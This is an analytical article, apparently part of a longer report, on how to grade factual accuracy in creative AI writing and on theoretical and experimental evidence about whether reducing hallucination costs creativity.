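Together, these ideas suggest a way to grade the accuracy of a creative text. The grader first works out what the prompt required to be true. Sometimes the user states this, for example by asking for a historically accurate story, and sometimes the purpose of the request makes it clear. Lewis describes an understanding between some authors and their readers that what is true in the fiction, at least on general questions, will match what the author believes about the world. Readers can learn from such fiction, but if the author is mistaken, they learn the mistake too. A parent who asks for a story that explains the sky relies on this kind of understanding.

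The grader then sorts the statements into three kinds and checks each kind against its own standard.

| Kind of statement | Example | Standard | When it is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere claim | "The real sky is blue because it reflects the ocean." | The world | It is false |
| Claim inside the story | "The giant had no color until he touched the sea." | The story's own rules, with the real world filling the gaps | Another part of the story contradicts it for no good reason |
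| Figure of speech | "Blue light plays pinball with the air." | Aptness | It doesn't suit the text, or it misleads readers about something the text is meant to explain |

When a sentence is doubtful, it helps to ask Searle's question of whether the writer would have to admit a mistake if the facts turned out to be different. Some sentences need more than one check. Holmes's walk to Paddington is invented, so it has to fit the rest of the story, but it takes place on real streets, so it also has to fit the map.

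The grader also needs to notice who is speaking. Lewis discusses a song in which an old Australian stockman called Ugly Dave boasts that he is "duke of every blasted thing". In the song he is lying, and a listener who believed him would misunderstand the song. Similarly, if a seagull in the giant story said that the sky reflects the ocean, and the giant laughed and corrected her, the story would contain no error. But if the seagull is the wise teacher and nobody corrects her, the child will probably believe her, so the grader should treat her explanation as a sincere claim.

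Two graders may classify the same sentence differently. Recording how they classified each statement before checking any facts would help them see whether they disagree about the kind of statement or about the facts. The rubric should specify how many points to deduct for each kind of error.

### Plot holes

A plot hole is a place where a story breaks its own rules. Suppose a giant is colorless every morning until he touches the sea, but one morning a fisherman sees him shining blue before he reaches the sea, and the story never explains how. To decide whether this is a mistake, the grader has to compare the two passages, because there are no real giants to check the story against.

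Many plot holes depend on facts the story doesn't state. If a character has breakfast in New York and lunch in Sydney on the same day, no two sentences have to contradict each other. The contradiction appears only when the reader fills in how fast people can travel, as Lewis's account says readers should. This is a plot hole in a realistic novel, but it may not be in a story about wizards. A judge that only looks for pairs of conflicting sentences will miss it in the novel, and one that applies real travel times to every story will wrongly report it in the wizard story.

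Lewis's fragments also suggest a way to measure how serious a contradiction is, although he used them for a different purpose. The grader can ask how much of the story must be cut to make the rest consistent. For Watson's wound, deleting a few words is enough. Lewis believes that Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* changes its conception of time travel partway through, and he suggests that the book without its final chapters might be a natural consistent fragment. Counting contradictions would treat these two cases alike, although the second affects the plot far more.

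An evaluator can test whether a judge detects contradictions by taking a consistent story and changing one fact so that it conflicts with a later passage, for example by having the giant turn blue before he reaches the sea. The judge then reads both versions. A good judge finds the contradiction in the altered story and reports none in the original. Including the original matters because a judge that reported a contradiction in every story would do well on altered stories alone.

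Some contradictions are deliberate, and the grader should not count them as errors. García-Carpintero points out that the talking rabbits and thinking cards that seem to make *Alice in Wonderland* impossible are explained at the end, when the reader learns that Alice was dreaming. He does not think every strange story needs such an explanation. Kafka's fiction is also dreamlike, though most of it is not presented as anyone's dream.

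### Hard cases

If the Great Fire of London breaks out in 1667 instead of 1666 in a realistic historical novel, the date is an error, even if everything else in the book is consistent with it. The characters are invented but the fire is the real one, just as Searle says that the war against Napoleon in *War and Peace* is the real war. The date isn't an error if the user asked for an alternate history, or if an old man in the novel is misremembering his youth. A novelist might also move the fire to suit the plot and admit it in an author's note. If there is no sign of a purpose, the grader should assume a mistake, and a more serious one if the user wanted the chapter for a history class.

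A metaphor is usually false if taken literally, so literal falsehood alone doesn't make it an error. Searle describes the remark that Hegel is "a dead horse on the philosophical market" as serious but nonliteral. The speaker is making a real claim about Hegel's standing, and that claim could be wrong. A grader can restate a metaphor's claim in plain words and check whether it is true.

Suppose the sky story describes the air as a blue stained-glass window. Blue glass lets blue light through and absorbs most of the rest, so a child who took the comparison seriously would expect the setting sun, which shines through more air, to look bluer. It looks redder, because the air scatters blue light out of the direct beam. The metaphor is misleading about the very thing the parent wanted explained, so it counts as an error here, though it would be fine in a love poem. Every comparison fails somewhere,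 and a grader who penalized harmless failures would discourage all figurative language.

Whether an invented quotation from a living person counts as an error depends heavily on where it appears. In a news article or an essay, quotation marks mean that the person used those words, so an invented quotation is an error even if it expresses her views accurately. If a story has a real politician make a speech at a glass giant's birthday party, no sensible reader will think that she gave it. A realistic story in which she admits at a private dinner to taking a bribe is harder to judge. Lewis imagines a scandalous political exposé by an insider, with characters called "Nicksen" and "Hague", where readers expect even the particular events to be true. If the story about the politician resembles that kind of fiction, readers may believe the confession, and the grader should flag it. The story may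 also harm her even if nobody takes it as fact, but that harm should be assessed separately.

A made-up citation in a brainstorm counts as an error. A user who asks for ten wild hypotheses about why octopuses change color doesn't take them as claims of fact, so a bad hypothesis is not a factual error. But if the model adds that a certain professor tested one of them in 2019, and no such study exists, the user can't tell that this part was invented. The citation therefore fails Anthropic's condition that both speakers know an assertion is performative, and the user may waste time looking for the paper. The same citation would be acceptable if the user had asked for an imaginary scholar's bibliography.

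Satire often makes a serious point through literally false statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a newspaper article that attacks a political position with relentless irony is still non-fiction. The grader should therefore check what the satire implies rather than what it literally says. For example, a mock press release announcing that a mayor will charge residents for air implies that the mayor has been raising fees. If the mayor has cut them, the satire is misleading.

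Readers may take a mock press release for news if someone posts it without the prompt that produced it. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz allows a false statement for the sake of a good joke only if it is harmless and the truth comes out within a few minutes. That rule works in conversation, but a copied text can circulate for years. It would be unfair to call the original answer inaccurate because someone later removed its context. A grader could note separately whether the joke is recognizable from the text alone, which matters more if the user plans to publish it. A judge that receives the press release without the prompt may also miss the joke and mark it as a factual error.

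## Is there a mathematical reason to expect a trade-off?

Mathematics gives a reason to expect one kind of trade-off. Computer scientists have proved that a model whose outputs follow the statistics of its training text will make up certain kinds of facts, and that a program that learns only from correct examples often can't cover everything valid without making errors. Neither result shows that an original answer is more likely to be false than a dull one, which is the trade-off people usually have in mind.

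### Facts that appear only once in training

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. To make the model's task as easy as possible, they assume that everything in the training data is true, each document contains at most one such fact, and no prompt pushes the model toward an error.

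If a model trains on a million posts about lunches, and half of them report a lunch that no other post mentions, the chance that the next post reports a lunch missing from the training data is also about half. If you took one post out at random, its lunch would be missing from the rest half the time, and the next post is in the same position as the one you took out. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

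Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if, on average, the facts it produces with a given probability appear in real text with that probability. The probability here is how often the model produces a fact unprompted, not the confidence it states when asked a question. A model that only repeated lunches from its training data would not be calibrated, because it would produce them about twice as often as real posts do. About half the lunches a calibrated model produces must therefore be ones it has never seen. It can't distinguish the unseen lunches that happened from the far larger number that didn't, so nearly all the unseen lunches it produces will be false.

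The exact result is a lower bound, which holds with at least 99 percent probability if all the unseen facts are equally likely:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F / H − 7 / √n.

Here M is the share of training documents whose fact appears only once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false facts, and n is the number of documents. If there are a million possible false lunches for every true one, the last two terms in the example are 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model makes up a lunch at least 49 percent of the time. If miscalibration is 0.5, the bound falls below zero, and the theorem no longer rules out a model that never makes anything up.

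Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be made much higher in general. They describe a simple program that usually repeats a fact from its training data and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random, in proportions set by M. The program is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most M, though it would be useless as a language model.

The bound does little to explain many of the errors that users complain about. Most published articles appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' web pages, so M is low for references and the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. The theorem also doesn't apply to facts that follow from rules. A model can learn to compare numbers and then correctly write that 17 is less than 252,395, even if nobody has written that before.

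Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Developers usually train a model first to predict text and then to give better answers, and the second stage can reduce hallucination by making the model less calibrated. They cite GPT-4, whose calibration on a multiple-choice test got worse after the second stage, although the test measured the usual kind of calibration rather than the kind they define. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to models that respond to prompts, including models that reason or search for information, and again found that the first stage would lead to errors even if the training data had none.

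### When new statements are almost always false

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. In the same mathematical setting, they conclude that this is not enough. Hallucination depends on whether the model ever produces a statement that was not in its training data, which they call innovation.

A model that hallucinates also innovates, because all the training data is true and any false statement must therefore be new. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/U, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and U is the number of statements missing from the training data. With at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, that bound is 99.9 percent. With the same numbers, their bound on the rate implies that, with probability at least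 99 percent, at least 90 percent of the model's new output is false. Spreading probability across many unseen statements doesn't help, because nearly all of them are false, and neither does concentrating it on one, because the model has no basis for choosing it.

If "innovation" meant originality, this would be the strongest argument for a trade-off between creativity and factuality. But the conclusion depends on assuming that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for facts like what someone ate for lunch, but wrong for arithmetic, physics or anything else a model can reason about. The setting also treats a statement as true only if the source of the training data could contain it. A new story about a glass giant would count as a hallucination if the source had no chance of producing it.

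Das and Srivastava tested how far the result depends on the assumption. They trained very simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the few words before it. People and four language models then judged whether each generated text could be a review. The share they rejected closely followed the share that was new. This is weak evidence about modern models, because the simple models can't reason and the judges were not checking facts. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern models, and that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

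### A guessing game with sets of numbers

A second line of research drops probabilities and asks what a program can learn from examples alone. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) define a "language" as any infinite set of strings. The strings can be sentences, but numbers make simpler examples. Suppose the program knows that a secret set is one of these:

| Candidate | Members |
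|---|---|
| Everything | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, … |
| Up to 1 | 1, 10, 100, 1,000, … |
| Up to 2 | 1, 2, 10, 100, 1,000, … |
| Up to 3 | 1, 2, 3, 10, 100, 1,000, … |
| and so on | the numbers up to n, and all powers of ten |

An opponent, called the adversary, secretly picks one of the candidate sets and lists its members one at a time, in any order, so that every member eventually appears. After each one, the program must output a number that belongs to the secret set and that the adversary hasn't yet listed. Nobody tells the program whether it was right. It succeeds if, from some round on, it makes no more errors.

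Suppose the adversary has listed 3, 1 and 2. The secret set could be "up to 3", "up to 4", any later candidate or "everything", and the program can't determine which. It can still safely output 10, because every candidate contains 10. It can keep outputting unlisted powers of ten forever without error.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that success is possible for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection that can be written as a numbered list, even an infinite one. The result surprised researchers because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that *identifying* the secret language from examples is impossible for most interesting collections.

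The method maintains a chain of candidates that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and moves further down the chain as the game goes on. Eventually it reaches a candidate that lies inside the secret set, and everything it outputs after that is valid. But the method cannot detect when it has gone far enough, so it may keep moving to smaller sets. If the secret set is "everything" and the adversary lists 1, 10, 2, 100, 3, 1,000 and so on, the method soon outputs only powers of ten. Only seven of the first million whole numbers are powers of ten, so its outputs are always valid but cover almost none of the set, which researchers call a lack of breadth.

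### Why full breadth is usually impossible

In the number game, no program can avoid errors and still be able to produce every member of the secret set. Suppose the adversary lists 1, 2 and 3, followed by one power of ten after another. If the secret set is "up to 3", the program must eventually drop 4 from its range of possible outputs. Once it does, the adversary lists 4 and goes back to powers of ten until the program drops 5, and then lists 5. If this continues forever, the adversary lists every number, so the secret set is "everything", yet the program has wrongly narrowed its range infinitely many times. If the program instead never narrows its range at some stage, the adversary can stay at that stage, and the program's range will include invalid numbers forever.

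Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a general version for examples drawn at random. If no program can identify the languages in a collection, then no program in a broad class can both avoid errors and achieve full breadth, however many examples it gets. The class includes every program that writes one token at a time, as today's language models do. For programs that eventually settle on a fixed range of outputs, the task remains impossible even if they are allowed to omit a finite number of valid strings.

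Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently proved a similar result without restricting the kind of program. They also used a weaker notion of breadth, which requires that there be some point at which the examples could stop and the program's outputs from before and after that point, together with the examples, would cover the whole language. Some collections of languages make even that impossible, and they give an exact test for identifying these collections.

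The obstacle disappears if the program also gets negative examples, which are strings labeled as *not* belonging to the secret language. Kalavasis and colleagues show that validity and full breadth are then possible together for every countable collection. If every string eventually gets a correct label, the program can do this by picking the first candidate on its numbered list that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the secret one differs from it on some string, and the program drops the candidate once that string's label arrives. Only finitely many candidates come before the secret one, so the program eventually settles on it. In the number game, learning that 4 is not in the set rules out "everything".

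Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a reason to train models on human feedback, which can identify wrong outputs. The result is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because the theorem assumes correct labels that eventually rule out every wrong candidate, while human raters label only a small sample of outputs and sometimes miss errors.

### Covering half of a language

Full breadth is a strict requirement, since a program fails it by missing a single valid string. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) instead measure breadth by degree. They put the strings in a fixed order, for example by importance, and measure the share of the first N strings of the secret language that the program ever outputs before the adversary lists them. Lower density is roughly the level this share stays above as N grows. The original method can have a density of zero, as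 the powers of ten show. Kleinberg and Wei found another method that makes only finitely many errors and always has a lower density of at least 1/8.

Later that year, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2, which is the best possible. Even a program that knows the secret set can't do better against an adversary that always lists the smallest number still available. The adversary lists 1, the program outputs 2, the adversary lists 3, the program outputs 4, and so on. The density is 1/2 because the program gets no credit for numbers the adversary lists first, not because half the language is beyond the program's reach.

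The same paper relaxes the rule that the adversary must eventually list the whole language, a condition no real training set meets. If the adversary lists only a part with lower density α, a program can still eventually stop making errors and produce output with a density of at least α/2.

*Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof of the 1/2 guarantee, which other researchers have formalized in the proof checker Lean. In the number game, the method works roughly as follows. The program starts by guessing that the secret set is "everything" and outputs the smallest number that neither side has named. It narrows its guess, say to "up to 50", only after a long wait. If the adversary then lists 51, the program returns to the broader guess and waits much longer before narrowing again. If the secret set is "up to 50", nothing contradicts the narrow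 guess and the errors stop. If it is "everything", the adversary can keep contradicting the program, but the program outputs many small numbers during the long waits, so it loses only a negligible share to the interruptions.

Cai and colleagues also show that a program that makes random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, if the adversary can't react to its outputs.

### What a fixed rate of errors buys

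All these programs eventually stop making errors, but real models do not. Kalavasis and colleagues asked how much breadth a program could gain if it were allowed a fixed rate of errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang study a version of this question in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (July 2026). They define the error rate as the long-run share of rounds with a wrong output. A program that errs only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but its error rate is zero. It has made 1,000 errors after a million rounds, and the share of rounds with errors keeps falling toward zero.

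Tolerating errors provably makes some otherwise impossible tasks possible. For every error rate above zero, there is a collection of languages for which a program can succeed at that rate but not at any lower one. Allowing infinitely many errors also makes more tasks possible than allowing only finitely many, even if the long-run error rate is zero. But for at least one collection, an adversary can prevent any given program from ever producing a correct string.

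Allowing more errors does not always increase breadth, however. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which a program can succeed with finitely many errors, but it covers a zero share of the language, and allowing a higher error rate never raises that share. They also show that the limits on coverage and error rate can be independent. For one collection, a program can cover 30 percent of the language at an error rate of 10 percent, but allowing more errors never raises coverage above 30 percent, and giving up coverage never lowers the error rate below 10 percent.

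These results don't transfer directly to language models, because the collections that separate one error rate from another are all uncountable, or too large to put in a numbered list. The languages that grammars or computer programs can define form a countable collection, because all the grammars and programs can be listed. For countable collections, Kleinberg and Wei's method already guarantees a density of 1/2 with finitely many errors.

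The paper also shows why it matters how errors are counted. A program could output the same correct string in nine rounds out of ten and a new false string in the tenth. Its error rate would be 10 percent, although nearly all its distinct outputs would be false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study programs that are not allowed to repeat an output, and find the same kinds of limits.

### From the theorems to real models

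Breadth measures coverage, so it is closer to diversity than to creativity. A program with almost no breadth might produce only ten stories, all of them brilliant. Novelty in the game is also easy to achieve, since any unlisted string counts as new. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that writes "this generator is good", then "very good", then "very very good". Its sentences are all valid and new, but not creative.

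A string is valid if it belongs to the secret set, whether or not it is true. If the set consists of good bedtime stories, the story of the giant who soaks up the sea is valid, and an accurate lecture on optics may not be. The theorems then describe a tension between covering all good stories and avoiding bad ones, which has nothing to do with factual accuracy.

The impossibility results also set a standard that hardly any real model could meet. Sampling usually gives every string some probability, however tiny. By the definitions of Kalavasis and colleagues, such a model has full breadth but fails on validity, even if it would produce a false string only once in a trillion outputs, too rarely for a user to notice. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about hallucination, which is why they set out to bound its rate rather than only prove that it is above zero.

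The positive results are no closer to practice. They guarantee that errors will stop after some round, but the program can't determine when it has reached that round. Charikar and Pabbaraju's method needs a number of examples that depends only on the secret language, not on the order in which the adversary lists it. But the program can't calculate that number, because the language is secret. The negative results assume an adversary that chooses the worst possible language, and sometimes the worst order of examples too. Ordinary training text is probably much more helpful.

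Real models also have options that the theorems leave out. The program in the game must output something in every round, whereas a model can say that it doesn't know. It can also look things up, as Kalai and Vempala recommend, by consulting a database of facts while writing. Search can't find a fact that nobody has posted, but a model that finds nothing can say so. None of these options makes a model less able to invent fictional characters, such as a glass giant.

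### An equation that assumes the trade-off

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make a more direct claim, that creativity and factuality are "fundamentally at odds" when a model generates text. They express this as

A + αC = κ,

where A is a model's accuracy, C is its creativity, α is a positive weight, and κ is the model's total capacity. Taking small changes on both sides gives dA = −α dC, so any gain in creativity means a loss of accuracy.

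The algebra is correct, but the first equation already contains the conclusion. It keeps a weighted sum of two quantities constant, so one has to fall when the other rises. Mohsin and colleagues introduce the equation as a natural framework, without deriving it from how models work or fitting it to measurements.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a model scores 70 for accuracy and 40 for creativity, so that κ is 90. Raising creativity to 60 then lowers accuracy to 60. But a better model might have a κ of 100 and score 75 for accuracy and 50 for creativity, beating both of the first model's original scores. Even for a single model, it is more plausible that κ is a ceiling, with A + αC ≤ κ. A model below the ceiling could improve both scores at once. Only experiments could show how close real models are to it.

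The paper also uses α in two incompatible ways. In the equation, α is the number of points of accuracy that a model loses for each point of creativity it gains. Later, Mohsin and colleagues write that α depends on the task and should be low for medical diagnosis and high for fiction, which makes it a measure of what users want. But a patient's preference for accuracy doesn't change how much accuracy a model loses by being creative. If α is a preference, then A + αC is a score that developers would like to raise, and there is no reason for the score to stay constant.

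The paper's proofs are only about errors, not creativity. For any list of models that a computer could generate, there is a set of correct answers on which every model makes at least one mistake. The proof defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's, and so on. A further theorem, that every model makes infinitely many such mistakes, is true, but the printed proof contains an error. It uses k mod (k + 1) to return to each model repeatedly, but that expression always equals k, so the proof reaches each model only once. The paper also shows that any model that must answer yes or no will make infinitely many mistakes about whether computer programs eventually stop.

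Mohsin and colleagues also repeat an argument that improvisation requires hallucination. It holds that a model that never went beyond its training data would make no errors but produce nothing new, so to be creative it must produce things its training data doesn't support. Such a model would make no errors if the training data is true, but going beyond the data doesn't have to produce errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program produces unseen strings forever, and after some point all of them are valid.

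The paper concedes that more random sampling can add variety to creative writing without making it less correct, because many continuations are valid. But according to Mohsin and colleagues, a model can't distinguish cases where many continuations are valid from cases where it lacks the relevant knowledge, so the same setting that adds variety to a story also produces false dates. That may be too pessimistic, since Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's probabilities, its internal state or its answers to follow-up questions.

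## Do methods that reduce errors make models less creative?

Some methods that reduce errors make models slightly less creative, but others don't. Making a model's choices less random usually makes its output less varied, and in older models it also reduces errors. But a model that checks its own draft can produce more varied output, and a better model can make fewer errors without its output becoming less varied. Most of the experiments measured how varied the output was, not how creative readers found it.

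### One dial from precise to creative

Early work treated accuracy and variety as a trade-off. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, started from top-p sampling, in which software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, then draws one of them at random. They suspected that this randomness harms accuracy most late in a sentence. A sentence can start in many ways, but few continuations of "Samuel Witwer's father is" are true, and their model continued with the made-up detail "a Lutheran minister".

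Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore narrows the choice as the sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence, the software uses

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t − 1)),

where λ sets how fast the choice narrows and ω is a floor. With p and λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the value is 0.9 for the first token and 0.59 for the fifth. It reaches the floor at the twelfth and returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins.

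They counted as errors any names of people, places and so on that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. For diversity, they measured the share of four-word sequences that were distinct across ten continuations of the same prompt. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the method reduced errors from 52.4 to 42.1 percent of names, but diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.55. Always choosing the most likely token reduced errors further, to 39.9 percent, but diversity was only 0.05. The method was still better than lowering p, because it made fewer errors at the same level of diversity.

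In early 2023, Microsoft gave users of its Bing chatbot a switch between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative". PC Gamer's *One of Bing's new ChatGPT personalities wrote me some seriously puggy fanfic* quotes Microsoft's description of the middle setting as "balancing accuracy and creativity in conversation". The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, as writing "Hallucinations = creativity" and calling a model with its hallucinations clamped down "super-boring". Parakhin complained that such a model keeps answering "I don't know" or only reads out search results, which makes it less helpful as well as less original. According to OnMSFT, a news site about Microsoft, he said that the modes used differently trained models and different prompts, so the switch changed more than a single setting.

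### What temperature does to accuracy

People often treat temperature as the setting that controls this tradeoff. Mohsin and colleagues write that raising it makes output more creative but less factually reliable. How much reliability falls depends on what the model has learned. Suppose two models, one well-informed and one misinformed, complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is". At T = 1, the well-informed model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. The misinformed model gives them 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. At T = 2, the probabilities become proportional to the square roots of these numbers.

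| Probability of "Canberra" | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed model | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Misinformed model | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A low temperature removes a well-informed model's occasional errors, but makes a misinformed model wrong every time. In a story, many continuations are valid, so a higher temperature doesn't cause such errors until the model starts producing words that make no sense.

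In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) found that raising the temperature of Llama 3-8B from 0.6 to 1.0 increased both its hallucination score and its creativity score. They used trivia questions with at least three accepted answers and had each model they tested answer every question 50 times. The hallucination score is the share of those answers that are wrong, and the creativity score is the number of different correct answers after software groups those with similar meanings.

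The creativity score is narrow, as He and colleagues acknowledge. It rewards a model for finding several known answers to a trivia question, none of which is original. An answer also counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer, even if the model adds something false. The two scores can't keep rising together, because a model that gets 45 of its 50 answers wrong can have at most five different correct ones. The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, so they are old and small by the standards of late 2026.

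Temperature affects accuracy less in newer models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 in four recent open models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts, keeping every other setting the same. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 15.8 percent of the questions completely at T = 0 and 16.0 percent at T = 1. It evidently failed on most questions because it lacked the knowledge to answer them, which changing the temperature can't fix. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found similarly small changes in most models, but the older Falcon-7B's score for agreement with the reference answers fell from 0.60 at T = 0 to 0.47 at T = 1.

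Raising the temperature is also a weak way to make a model more creative. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six people rated the stories on five-point scales, comparing each with the story the model wrote when it always chose the most likely token. Each one-point increase in temperature raised novelty ratings by about 0.3 points and lowered coherence ratings by about 0.24 points. The study didn't measure truth, and its estimates are rough because they come from only 31 stories, all written from one prompt.

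The drawbacks of raising the temperature are clearer at high settings. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) tested Llama 3-8B on designing molecules that met a chemical constraint. Diversity rose steadily between temperatures of 0.25 and 1.5. The success rate held steady or improved slightly up to about 1.0, then fell at 1.25 and 1.5. Sen and colleagues found no discernible link between temperature and how well outputs fulfilled their tasks.

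### Three ways of reducing errors

Banerjee and colleagues tested methods more elaborate than turning down the temperature. They expected every method to suppress creativity, because an unusual association of ideas can look like a hallucination.

In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers them, recommends changes, and writes a new version. For the story of the glass giant, one question might be whether the sky is blue over the Sahara. Since it is, the ocean can't be what makes it blue, and the model could correct the closing line without changing the giant.

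DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) changes how the software picks each token. A language model is a stack of layers, each working on the previous layer's output, and the software normally uses only the last layer's probabilities. DoLa also calculates probabilities from earlier layers and finds the layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's. It then favors tokens that became more likely between that layer and the last one. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital, and the earlier layer gives Sydney 0.5 and Canberra 0.3, while the last layer gives each 0.45. DoLa divides the last layer's probabilities by the earlier layer's, which gives 0.9 for Sydney and 1.5 for Canberra. If no other token is likely enough to be considered, rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives Canberra 0.625 and Sydney 0.375, which breaks the tie in favor of the right answer.

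In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for the passages most similar to the prompt and adds them (three, in this experiment) to the prompt before the model answers.

The programming test, NeoCoder, has 199 contest problems, each with about 30 human solutions. It bans up to five programming techniques, adding one ban at a time. Convergent creativity is the share of programs that work and obey the bans. Divergent creativity is the average share of a program's techniques that no human solution uses. For example, a program gets 0.2 for divergent creativity if exactly one of its five techniques appears in no human solution.

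The story test, CS4, has 50 story requests, each with 7 to 39 constraints. GPT-4 writes a basic story, and the model being tested revises it to fit the constraints. Convergent creativity is a judge's coherence rating (1 to 5) divided by 5, then multiplied by the share of constraints met. Divergent creativity is D₂ × D₃ × D₄, where Dₙ is the share of the story's n-word sequences that are distinct. For example, a story scores 0.84 if 90 percent of its two-word sequences, 95 percent of its three-word sequences and 98 percent of its four-word sequences are distinct.

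Banerjee and colleagues ran NeoCoder on three Llama models (with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Qwen-Coder 7B. They ran CS4 on the two smaller Llama models and Mistral. Convergent creativity hardly changed. The table shows the percentage change in divergent creativity from each model's score without the method, so a gain of 12.5 percent would raise a score of 0.20 to 0.225.

| Method | NeoCoder (programs) | CS4 (stories) |
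|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Llama 1B up to +12.5%; Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder +2% to +4%; Mistral −3% to +2% | Llama 1B and 8B +5% to +8%; Mistral about +2% |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5%; Mistral once +3% | Llama 1B down to −8%; Llama 8B and Mistral −3% to −2% |
| Retrieval | From −5% (Llama 8B) to +3% (Llama 70B) | Not tested |

Verification raised these creativity scores and DoLa lowered them, which is good evidence that methods that reduce errors don't always reduce creativity. But the effects are small, and the largest increases and decreases both come from the smallest model. Each result is an average of only three runs, so some of the changes of 2 or 3 percent may be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between DoLa and retrieval is especially weak. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that DoLa reduces divergent creativity and that retrieval has no effect, but the largest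 drop on NeoCoder came from retrieval.

Retrieval also had little chance to help, because the search often found nothing relevant. The collection consisted of programming tutorials, documentation and code, while the contest problems are written as short stories. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that better documents could make programs more correct and more original by showing the model unfamiliar approaches.

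A more serious gap is that Banerjee and colleagues report how the methods changed creativity, but not how much they reduced hallucination on the same tasks. Verification might have raised the diversity score without preventing any errors on them. Verification also makes the model write a second version, and rewriting alone might add variety. Researchers could test this by asking the model to revise its draft without checking any facts. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questions keep a model from settling on its first idea, but they did not isolate the cause.

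Both tests use diversity as a loose proxy for creativity. The story score measures whether phrases repeat, so a story with a stale plot scores well if its wording is varied. The program score counts an unfamiliar technique even if the program doesn't work.

Banerjee and colleagues also studied why DoLa lowered the scores. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to predict whether it was about to write a program that scored high on divergent creativity. Activity in the early layers predicted this better than activity in the later ones. DoLa subtracts an early layer's influence, so it may remove some of what makes the output varied. They then modified DoLa to strengthen the five layers most closely linked to creativity and weaken the five least linked. This raised divergent creativity in Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering convergent creativity. The result is promising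 but doesn't show that the modified method still prevents factual errors, because neither creativity score measures them.

### Making a model more creative and checking what it loses

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, tried to increase creativity instead of reducing errors. They gave models creative prompts such as "Surprise me" and uncreative ones such as "Be precise", and estimated how much each of a model's weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs) mattered for each kind. They then enlarged the weights that ranked near the top for the creative prompts but not for the uncreative ones.

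Schapiro and colleagues tried this on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One test asked for ten nouns as unrelated in meaning as possible, and the method raised models' scores by up to 14 percentile points relative to human results. Scores on this test seem to depend more on the model than on its temperature, since *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found that models kept much the same ranking at temperatures from 1.0 to 2.0. Schapiro and colleagues also recruited 720 people to rate longer answers, including unusual uses for everyday objects and ideas for game-show challenges. The raters found the uses suggested by the altered models more original and surprising, but less useful.

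The loss of usefulness fits a pattern already present in the unaltered models. Among their suggested uses, usefulness had a correlation of −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise. For example, using a paperclip to hold papers together is useful but dull, while turning a book into a giant marimba (one of the altered models' suggestions) is original but not very practical. These correlations are not evidence that original answers contain more errors, because an idea can be impractical without containing a false claim.

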